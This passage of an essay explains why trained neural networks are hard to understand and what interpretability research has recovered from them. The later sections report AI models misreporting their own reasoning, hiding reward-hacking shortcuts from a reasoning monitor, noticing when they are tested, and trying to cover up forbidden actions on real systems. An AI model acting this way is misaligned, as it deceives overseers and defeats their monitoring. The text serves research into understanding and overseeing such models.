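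A breeder would have changed *a* and *b* at random and kept the changes that lowered the loss. Each trial would have given him only one number, the new loss, which is the limit Turing noticed in teaching by reward and punishment. The gradient gives a number for every weight. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate it, works backwards from the error through the layers and takes about as much computation as running the network twice more. Testing the weights of a billion-weight network one at a time would require running it a billion times.

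Unlike breeding, gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly as the weights change. Thompson's settings were bits, which are either 0 or 1, so he could not have changed one slightly to see which direction improved the result.

### Breeding that imitates the gradient

If the weights can change by small amounts, breeding can come very close to gradient descent. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made *n* variants of a network by adding random numbers to all its weights. Variant *i* has the weights θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers and σ sets their size. It earns a score Fᵢ, which is higher for better performance. They estimated the gradient of the score as

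(1/*n*σ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ.

Each random change counts in proportion to its score, so the changes that helped outweigh the ones that hurt. (Strictly, this estimates the gradient of the average score in the neighbourhood of θ.)

The two-weight network shows how well this can work. Take σ = 0.1, let each random number be +1 or −1 to keep the arithmetic simple, and try all four combinations:

| *a* | *b* | Output | Loss |
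|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.31 | 13.62 |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.71 | 18.40 |
| 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.89 | 16.89 |
| 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.09 | 15.29 |

If the score is the negative of the loss, the formula gives 7.96 for *a* and 15.98 for *b*, while the exact answers are 8 and 16. The estimate used no calculus, and the person making it could have treated the network as a black box.

Computers that share this work need to exchange only their scores, because each can regenerate the others' random numbers. With 1,440 of them working in parallel, Salimans and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. Some of the humanoids walked sideways or backwards. The researchers never saw these gaits with the gradient-based method they used for comparison.

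Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that an even simpler kind of breeding, with one network instead of a population, has the same effect. The computer adds a small random number to every weight, keeps the mutant if the loss hasn't risen, and otherwise restores the old weights. If the mutations are small enough, the loss around the current weights is practically a straight slope, so surviving mutants have all moved at least slightly downhill but are as likely to have drifted sideways in one direction as in the opposite one. Averaged over many runs from the same start, the sideways drift cancels, leaving gradient descent with steps of a fixed average length. If the computer also sometimes keeps a worse mutant, with probability e^(−βΔL) when the loss rises by ΔL, the average path follows ordinary gradient descent with a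 learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the random numbers. A single run follows the same path with random noise added.

The proof covers small changes to a fixed set of numbers. It doesn't cover Hillis's method of exchanging parts between parents, or methods that change which units are connected. But it does make it unlikely that networks are hard to understand because of accidents that random mutation leaves behind. If that were the reason, gradient descent ought to produce much clearer networks, and it doesn't.

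### Improvement without better offspring

Language models have billions of weights, and few people expected random variants to help tune them. In a space of *d* dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so only about 1/√*d* of its length points the right way. For seven billion weights, this is about one part in 84,000. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues from this geometry that plain evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable for language models.

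The geometry is right, but the conclusion is too strong. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned every weight in models with up to eight billion weights, using just 30 variants per step. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model uses arithmetic to combine a few numbers into a target number. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. One seven-billion-weight model went from solving 31.2 per cent of the puzzles to solving 66.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning, which uses gradients to make rewarded answers more likely, reached 55.1 per cent at best. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 variants per step. They also proved that the method's steps converge to the gradient as networks get larger, provided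 the random changes shrink fast enough.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that a model trained with an evolution strategy can keep improving even when all its variants are worse than it. The original evolution strategy, from 1965, kept the better of a parent and its one offspring, and Salimans and colleagues still thought it crucial that some variants occasionally beat the network they came from. The 2026 finding held in language models learning Countdown and a small version of Sudoku, and in a network of 60,000 weights learning to recognise handwritten digits. Early in training, a good share of the variants beat the parent. Later almost none did, but the parent kept improving.

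A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that moving sideways lowers every variant's score by ten points, while the tiny part of its movement along the gradient raises the score by a point for half the variants and lowers it by a point for the rest. Every variant then scores nine or eleven points below the parent. The ones at minus nine still went the right way along the gradient, so the computer adds their changes to the parent and subtracts the changes of the others. With the settings Dailey and colleagues used for their language models, the parent moves half as far along the gradient as one of these variants did, which raises its score by half a point. It moves only about one-eleventh as far sideways as a variant did, because the sideways parts of the 30 changes mostly cancel. If the drop in score from moving sideways grows with the square of the distance, it shrinks from ten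 points for a variant to less than a tenth of a point for the parent.

Dailey and colleagues also tried a method closer to ordinary breeding. They picked the best of the 30 variants and moved the parent a short way towards it. This worked, but clearly less well than the weighted average. Replacing the parent with the best variant would have made the model worse at almost every step later in training.

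"Evolution" is a misleading name for this method. Arnold's enzymes and Thompson's circuits improved because variants that did better than their parents were used to produce the next generation. In evolution strategies, no variant has to do better than its parent. The computer uses their scores to work out a direction in which to adjust the network, then discards all the variants.

### More than one way to be right

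In the two-weight network, any pair of weights whose product is 6 gives zero loss. A network with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 gives the same output for every input as one with 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. Larger networks have the same freedom, and reordering the units in a layer also leaves their behaviour unchanged, as long as each unit keeps its own connections. For a layer of a hundred units, reordering alone gives about 10¹⁵⁸ different lists of weights for the same behaviour.

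These differences don't matter to anyone who wants to understand the network, because the calculation is essentially the same. But two networks can also reach the same answers by different routes. Take a staircase lamp with a switch at each end, which is on when the switches are in different positions. Let *x* and *y* be the positions, each 0 or 1. A network with two hidden units, each of which replaces a negative total with zero, can control the lamp like this:

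*p* = max(0, *x* + *y*), *q* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), lamp = *p* − 2*q*.

It counts the switches that are on and makes a correction if there are two. Another network uses

*p* = max(0, *x* − *y*), *q* = max(0, *y* − *x*), lamp = *p* + *q*,

which measures how far apart the switches are. Both networks get all four cases right, so training on those cases gives no reason to prefer either. But suppose both switches stick halfway, at 0.5. The network that counts turns the lamp fully on, and the one that measures the difference leaves it off. The training goal settled what the networks do in the four cases and left their workings open, and the workings determine what happens in a fifth.

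In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a four-billion-weight language model on four tasks in turn, once with evolution strategies and once with reinforcement learning. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as reinforcement learning did, and in a nearly perpendicular direction.

The models may still work in similar ways. When Hoy and colleagues averaged the two models' weights, the mixture did about as well on the tasks as either model, which would be surprising if they relied on incompatible methods. Much of the extra distance seems to be random drift that makes little difference to the tasks, though it does make some difference elsewhere. By the end, the model tuned with evolution strategies had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent on a test of general knowledge, while the one tuned with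 reinforcement learning had risen to 78.3. On a test of following instructions, the first model gained 2.2 points and the second lost 1.3.

Researchers disagree about how general such losses are. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) makes the general claim in its title, but *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the result comes from one model, one training task, a small set of examples and a single test of other abilities. Either way, two models with nearly the same score on a task can differ in abilities that weren't part of the training goal.

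### Units with several jobs

A network would be easier to understand if each unit did one job. Someone could then find the unit for dogs, see what activates it, and follow its connections. Researchers have found some units like this, but Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that most units in language models respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Anthropic's researchers call this superposition. It lets a network represent more features (properties of its input, such as being about dogs) than it has units.

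Suppose a layer with two units must represent three subjects: dogs, tax and Portugal. The network can use the values (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for tax and (−0.5, −0.87) for Portugal. Drawn as arrows, these pairs point 120 degrees apart. To test for a subject, the next layer multiplies the two units' values by that subject's pair, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. For a sentence about dogs, the total for dogs is 1, and the totals for tax and Portugal are both −0.5, which become zero. For a sentence about dogs and tax, the network adds their pairs, and the test gives 0.5 for each of them and zero for Portugal, which is weaker but still correct. The scheme fails only for a sentence about all three subjects, because their pairs add up to zero.

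The left-hand unit has no meaning apart from its partner. Somebody who watched it alone would see −0.5 for both tax and Portugal, and might wrongly conclude that it detects some obscure connection between them. A larger layer, with thousands of dimensions, has far more nearly perpendicular directions than units, so it can hold a great many features if only a few of them occur at once. This is the same geometry that makes most random variants nearly useless.

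Training doesn't reward a network for being easy to understand. Giving each feature its own unit would use up the network's units sooner, and if this raised the loss, gradient descent would move the network away from that arrangement. Thompson's circuits became hard to understand for a similar reason.

### "Grown" rather than built

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer in the study of networks' inner workings, often says that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei quotes this and compares training with growing a plant. Developers choose a network's general design, data and training method but don't decide its exact structure, just as a gardener chooses a plant's species, water, light and perhaps a trellis but doesn't decide the exact structure that grows. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin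 Wattenberg makes the same comparison with a tomato plant, which people can water and weed around without any idea how it works.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the idea to argue, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), that superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods. Their second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers are creating AIs that do things nobody asked for. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, he described training as tuning trillions of knobs trillions of times. He said people understand the process that turns the knobs but don't quite understand how the resulting machine talks.

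Nobody specified how a trained network works, so its makers don't know this just from having made it. They also can't rule out behaviour that never came up in training, as the staircase lamp shows. This part of the argument seems right, but it doesn't follow that nobody can find out how a network works. A botanist can study tomatoes even if the gardener who planted them doesn't know how they grow.

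On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the question *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* They attack the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for assuring the British Parliament that recent advances had solved the problem. But they answer "Probably" to the question of whether intelligence is understandable in principle. Amodei was more hopeful, and bet that within five to ten years researchers would have a reliable way to diagnose problems inside even very advanced models. They disagree largely about whether researchers will understand these systems in time.

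The comparison with plants makes networks sound more inaccessible than they are. A gardener can't list every molecule in a tomato plant, or grow the same plant again with one molecule changed, but a programmer can do the equivalent with a network in seconds. Amodei also overstates the case when he calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. A comment under the forum post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* groups trained networks with plant varieties and most drugs, rather than with planes and bridges. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

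Another forum post, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, questions the common assumption on the forum that AI is hard to understand because of its trained tables of numbers. Lillicrap and Kording's point about everyday knowledge supports this doubt, since even a handwritten program containing all of that knowledge would be too long for anyone to know. Training adds to the difficulty because the network's parts come without labels and often do several jobs at once, but some of the difficulty comes from how much the network has learned.

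### What philosophers mean by opacity

Many later writers have used the definition of opacity that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009 (quoted in Müller 2025, *Deep opacity in AI*). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning roughly everything that bears on what anyone can learn from it. Humphreys also defined a stronger kind, essential opacity, in which the person could never know all of these elements because of the kind of being they are.

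He had computer simulations in mind, but the definition covers almost any long calculation. No one could follow every step as a computer adds a trillion numbers, yet nobody finds the sum mysterious. Whether the calculation counts as opaque depends on which steps are relevant, which the definition doesn't specify.

Humphreys added that a neural network's representation of the world is spread over many units, and that people know little about how the network builds it. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains why Humphreys thought this might push people out of the centre of science. In psychiatry, for instance, experts used to pick out the important measurements in a brain scan, such as the thickness of the cortex. A network can now construct its own measurements, which may not match any in the textbooks. Ratti replies that control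 comes in degrees, and that Humphreys neglects other parts of the process that scientists still control.

Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, distinguished three kinds of opacity in 2016. A company or government may keep its program secret. A person may have the program but lack the training to read it. Even an expert with full access may be unable to follow a program produced by machine learning, because it is so large and doesn't reach answers the way people do. Publishing a program removes the secrecy and education helps people read it, but neither would be enough to make a large neural network understandable.

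Some philosophers go further and say that nobody could understand certain systems. Müller calls this deep opacity. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, say that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. Their case for opacity in practice is strong. A model may have too many connections for anyone to examine, and its makers may replace it before a review is finished. Their argument for opacity in principle is that such systems determine part of their own programs without anyone necessarily overseeing it. But this only explains why nobody knows the workings yet. Lem made the same jump, from saying that nobody needs to know how a black box works to saying that nobody can.

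Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue more carefully that some opacity may be permanent. They distinguish prediction opacity, ignorance of the patterns in the world that a trained network has picked up, from learning opacity, ignorance of how its weights developed during training. One puzzle about learning is "grokking", in which a network that memorised its examples long ago suddenly starts to do well on new ones. Even with a complete record of every weight at every step, the programmers can still be unable to explain why this happened when it did.

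Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three features that training shares with complicated natural systems such as the weather. One is sensitivity to the starting point. They illustrate it with the rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*), which biologists use as a simple model of a population. Ten repetitions starting from 0.51 give about 0.530, but ten starting from 0.52 give about 0.996. Programmers start a network with random weights, and a modest change in how they draw those weights can determine whether training succeeds.

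Feedback also makes trained networks hard to understand, because each weight's next change depends on the other weights, which are changing too. In the two-weight network, the gradient's entry for *a* contains *b*, and vice versa. It is easy to work out the consequences for two weights, but nobody has found a manageable formula for billions, so researchers run experiments and generalise from the results.

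Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. Researchers who taught a network to recognise shapes got different results depending on when they switched from easy shapes, such as squares and circles, to more varied ones. In another experiment, changing one training image, too slightly for anyone to see, reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity "may be irreducible", because removing these features would change how networks learn. The evidence supports this for detailed forecasts of training. But they admit that training differs from the weather, because a programmer knows the starting weights exactly and can repeat the run, while a meteorologist can't measure the atmosphere exactly. They also suggest looking for regularities on a larger scale, where much may be predictable even if the path of a single weight is not.

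They go too far in suggesting that research into reducing opacity might be "a pipe dream" unless it builds interpretable systems from the start. Their evidence is about how networks learn, and people can study a finished network without knowing how it learned.

The distinction between learning and prediction helps with the three questions of understanding. Learning opacity concerns how the search arrived at a system. People who train networks know the procedure but often can't say why it led to these weights and not others. Prediction opacity mostly concerns how the system works. The third question, why its result is right, is about justification. Müller quotes Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's revision of Humphreys's definition, which is based on whether a person can survey every step of the justification. This is easy for some tasks. For example, anyone can check that 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 is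 950 without knowing how the model found the answer or how its weights came about.

The three questions also make Humphreys's definition more precise, because which elements are relevant depends on the question. Secrecy and technical illiteracy can limit who is able to know the answer to any of the three, but they don't affect whether there is an answer short enough for a person to grasp.

### Whether a short explanation exists

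Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who runs a software company, argued in a 2024 essay on machine learning that there need not be an understandable explanation of how a trained network works. His argument grew out of his work on rows of black and white cells that follow simple rules. In Rule 30, one such system, each new row depends on the one above it. If a cell's left neighbour was white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour was black. If the left neighbour was black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour were both white. Starting from one black cell, and writing 1 for black, the middle column runs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, with no obvious pattern. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do faster than by running it.

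For the essay, he trained systems not much more complicated than this, some of them by random mutation. They learned to do what he wanted, but he could find no recognisable mechanism in them. He compared training to building a wall from irregular stones instead of bricks. The builder uses whatever stones happen to fit, and their shapes have no further explanation. Von Neumann had suspected something similar of the brain, suggesting that an object might be its own simplest description.

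Wolfram's argument is a good reason not to assume that every neural network has a short explanation. But irreducibility means there is no shortcut to a result, and understanding doesn't always require one. Anyone who has read the rule understands how Rule 30 works, though they would have to calculate a thousand rows to know what the thousandth looks like. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can run it to get an answer, but people want to know which parts of the calculation matter for that answer. There may be a useful explanation of this even if there is no faster way to get the answer.

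Researchers have also found a lot of structure in trained networks. Amodei reports that Anthropic identified more than 30 million features in one medium-sized language model, and could trace some of the model's steps from one feature to another. This would be surprising if networks were just heaps of stones that happened to fit. But he also thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million is at most about 3 per cent, and researchers probably found the clearest features first. These findings are compatible with Wolfram's view, because he expects irreducible processes to contain pockets of regularity. It is still uncertain how much of a network's computation takes place in such pockets.

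Why a trained network is hard to understand may depend on the network and on what people want to know about it. Ratti mentions that a network may sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information that somebody accidentally left in the image. A doctor who wants to rule this out needs only a reliable account of what the network uses to identify cancer, not a short explanation of the whole network.

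## What examining trained networks has recovered

Language models learn their own strategies in training, and these "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. If Lem was right that nobody can know how a black box works, the strategies will stay inscrutable. Researchers have tested his claim by examining the internal workings of trained networks. They have explained one very small network almost completely, but have traced only some of the steps in large ones.

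### A network that adds by turning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add on a clock with 113 hours. The count returns to 0 at 113, so 100 + 50 makes 37. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest to test it.

The network was a transformer, the type used for language models, but it had only one layer, with 512 hidden units. It soon memorized the training sums but still got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. Stein and Raidl count this delayed improvement, called "grokking", among the puzzles of how networks learn.

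The network had learned to add by rotation. On a clock, 9 is 270 degrees clockwise from the top and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2, the right answer for 9 + 5 on a clock. No extra step is needed to remove the full turn.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. If *w* is the angle for one hour, it combines the two numbers *a* and *b* using formulas from school trigonometry:

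cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*,

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.

It then gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The right answer scores 1, because its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and every other answer scores less.

On a clock with 113 hours, however, one hour is only 3.2 degrees, so the number next to the right answer would score 0.998. The network avoids this problem by using five circles at once. One hour is 14/113 of a full turn on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. Neighbouring numbers on the clock are therefore far apart on the circles. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the next number about −2.

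People can easily read a neat story like this into a table of numbers, so Nanda and colleagues checked it in several ways. They found that 433 of the 512 hidden units mostly followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle. When they replaced the activity of all 433 with these formulas, the loss rose by 3 per cent, from a tiny starting value, and the network got just as many answers right.

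They also removed parts of the output. Removing any one of the five circles raised the loss sharply, but removing everything except the five circles lowered it by 70 per cent. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because removing anything important that it had missed would have raised the loss.

Knowing about the circles also let Nanda and colleagues explain the sudden jump. They measured how well the network would have done at different points in training with only the five circles. The circles started forming after about 1,400 passes, long before the jump, but the memorised answers interfered with them. Training also kept pulling all the weights towards zero. Because the circles needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did, this pull eventually removed the memorised answers, and the test results improved suddenly. Without that pull, or something like it, the network never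 learned to do new sums.

People can therefore answer all three questions of understanding for this network, at least in outline. They know how it works, a good deal about how training arrived at it, and why its answers are right, because the trigonometric formulas hold for all numbers. Hillis never had such an explanation for his sorting network. So the claim that nobody can know how a trained network works is not true of all of them. But the analysis took a lot of manual work on a network that did one simple task, and it still didn't let the researchers predict when the jump would happen in a new run.

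### Other networks, other methods

An explanation of one network may not fit another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which changing the training settings produced different mechanisms for the same sums. Some simpler networks used every available circle, while transformers used only a few. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other mathematical operations. It describes a general method that the networks share, but the specific components they learn vary between training runs.

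Networks also learned to multiply on such a clock, but when researchers searched for circles, they found all of them in use at once, which suggested that the networks multiplied in a more complicated way than they added. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the complication came from the analysis. The researchers had looked for circles on which *adding* 1 always means turning by the same angle, but the networks used circles on which *multiplying* by a certain number always means turning by the same angle.

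For example, on a clock with seven hours, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except zero is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, which are the second and third powers, you add 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is 5 on this clock.) People used tables of logarithms in the same way before they had calculators. The network turns each number into a power and adds the exponents on a circle. Viewed this way, it uses only a few circles, and its units sort neatly into groups.

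The network was no simpler after the researchers changed their tool. Failure to find a pattern is therefore weak evidence that there is none. This also applies to Wolfram's systems, in which he could find no recognisable mechanism, though he may still be right about them.

### A chip that resisted analysis

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried popular methods of brain research on a device that engineers already understood, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated all of its roughly 3,500 transistors as the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. This gave them more complete data than neuroscientists have about any brain.

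One standard method is to damage a part and see what stops working. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and found some that stopped only one of the three games. Each of these transistors does a small, general job, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to depend on when the others didn't, so it would be misleading to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors. Other methods also found patterns in the data, but none revealed how the chip was organised.

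So a machine can resist analysis even if people designed it and a short explanation of it exists. This helps the case that neural networks are understandable, because failed attempts to explain them don't prove otherwise. But it also casts doubt on apparent successes, since damaging a part can produce a tidy result that means very little. Nanda and colleagues went further and replaced parts of their network with the formulas their explanation predicted.

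### Tracing a language model

Nobody has explained a language model as fully as that. The most ambitious attempt so far is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Many of its units respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. The substitute approximately reproduces what the original units do. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

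To trace an answer, researchers run the substitute model on one prompt and add a correction wherever it differs from the original. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, discard the minor contributions, and group similar features by hand. The resulting diagram shows the steps in the substitute, so they test it on the original model by suppressing or adding features and checking whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

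For example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut also runs directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised the answer to this question, the swap shouldn't have had that effect.

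The method can also produce results that contradict what its users expect. The researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and expected it to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the next line, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Changing those features affected the last word only when the change was made at the line break. The researchers found planned words like these in about half the poems they examined.

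To add 36 and 59, the model uses two routes in parallel. One estimates from the rough sizes of the numbers that the total is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and something like a memorised table, in which a 6 plus a 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95.

This works because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. If the rough estimate is off by less than five, the nearest number with the right last digit must be the answer. Neither route carries a digit from one column to the next. The features for the last digits were also active in texts with no written sum, including journal references where the model had to work out the year from the volume number.

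Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but even their successful diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does, and they chose the interesting ones to publish. The corrections they add to the substitute model have no interpretation. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on, and in some cases that may be what needs explaining.

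### What models write about how they work

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, which was nothing like what their tracing had found. Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added it to the 3 and the 5.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, and separately learned to do sums through changes to its weights that improved its answers. Lem's jumper can't explain how he gets over his ditch either, but he doesn't claim that he can. Claude confidently described a method it hadn't used, which is worse than no answer for anyone who relies on the description.

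Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can mislead people too. In another test, the researchers asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and told it that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model couldn't calculate such a cosine. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times this made 4. The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The tracing showed that the model had got the 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer, although its written steps looked like a calculation.

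Written reasoning is still useful for catching bad behaviour, because models often mention what they are about to do. Developers can damage this source of information during training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

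The training run was small and didn't contribute to any product. As training went on, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause.

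If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, these figures imply that shortcuts the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have thought the training was going very well. Dragan and Popa cite the case to illustrate why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

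There are dangers besides such a penalty. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test didn't exist yet.

### Chess ideas that people could learn

Researchers have also tried to extract knowledge from a network and teach it to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues worked with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. It plays far better than any person, so its network may contain ideas about chess that nobody has thought of.

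AlphaZero examines several ways a game might continue and chooses one. Schut and colleagues looked for directions in its internal values along which the chosen continuation consistently scored higher than the rejected ones. They treated each direction as a possible concept, and kept it only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

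The researchers then tested the concepts on four leading grandmasters. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then saw how AlphaZero would have continued from them, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

The study was small, with only a dozen or so positions in each stage, so a gain of 6 points amounts to about one more correct answer. If the grandmasters had learned nothing and each was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still have improved one time in sixteen. No comparison group practised with ordinary chess puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the task, or to AlphaZero's style in general.

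If the gain is real, the grandmasters learned from examples, much as they would from a stronger player who was bad at explaining, without needing to know how AlphaZero calculates anything. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp, but they had already thrown out the concepts that the weaker network couldn't learn. The study can therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's extra knowledge, but it gives little evidence of how much.

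### Why the laboratories changed their aims

Two of the leading groups have since stopped trying to explain whole networks. Neel Nanda, who had led the work on the adding network, published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* with seven colleagues at Google DeepMind in December 2025. They had turned from what they called ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI, where they could measure whether a method helped.

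One of their reasons was an experiment at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which makes a test less informative about how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal values that corresponded to this recognition, and shifted the values the opposite way. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones. The method did not require an explanation of how the model recognised a test.

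Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand how networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Full understanding has proved difficult to reach, and the team now concentrates on research that can improve safety within about 18 months.

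Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency. Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do, and investigators need to find out why. Models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for this, so supervisors increasingly need some way to look inside the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

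The best current method translates a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this with two copies of the model. One copy receives a list of internal values and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the values. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the values.

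This training does not reward the description for being true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, using a false remark about the weather to stand for something else. In practice the descriptions mostly make sense, and they become more informative as training continues. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was in a test without saying so, and the researchers confirmed this by other methods. Lem's scholars in "A History of Bitic Literature" also relied on machines to interpret what other machines had written.

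Another tool, the Jacobian lens, turns the values at a given layer into a list of words for the concepts represented there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) describe a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, partly because it ignores data that had made the readings noisy. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate activity into text on models in use, but these tools aren't reliable enough to be the main protection.

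Some researchers think the laboratories gave up on full explanation too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire offers the working hypothesis that most single units are understandable. A famous unit in an early image network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and hardly any units in that network's last layer made sense. Cammarata blames faults in the network's design and poor tools rather than superposition. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. He also says that people can now understand most units in language models with up to trillions of weights.

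If he is right, much of the difficulty of reading single units came from fixable causes. In a forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) summarises related evidence from Goodfire. In one type of language model, removing the weakest 92 per cent of unit activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent, so researchers may be able to ignore most of the units on any given text. Testingthewaters praises this work but points out that people wanted interpretability largely to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A label that fits a unit on ordinary text may not fit it in those situations, and a small average increase in loss can hide a large change in a rare case.

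Clear units also wouldn't be enough by themselves, since Hillis could follow every step of his sorting network and still not explain it.

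## Whether results are enough without understanding

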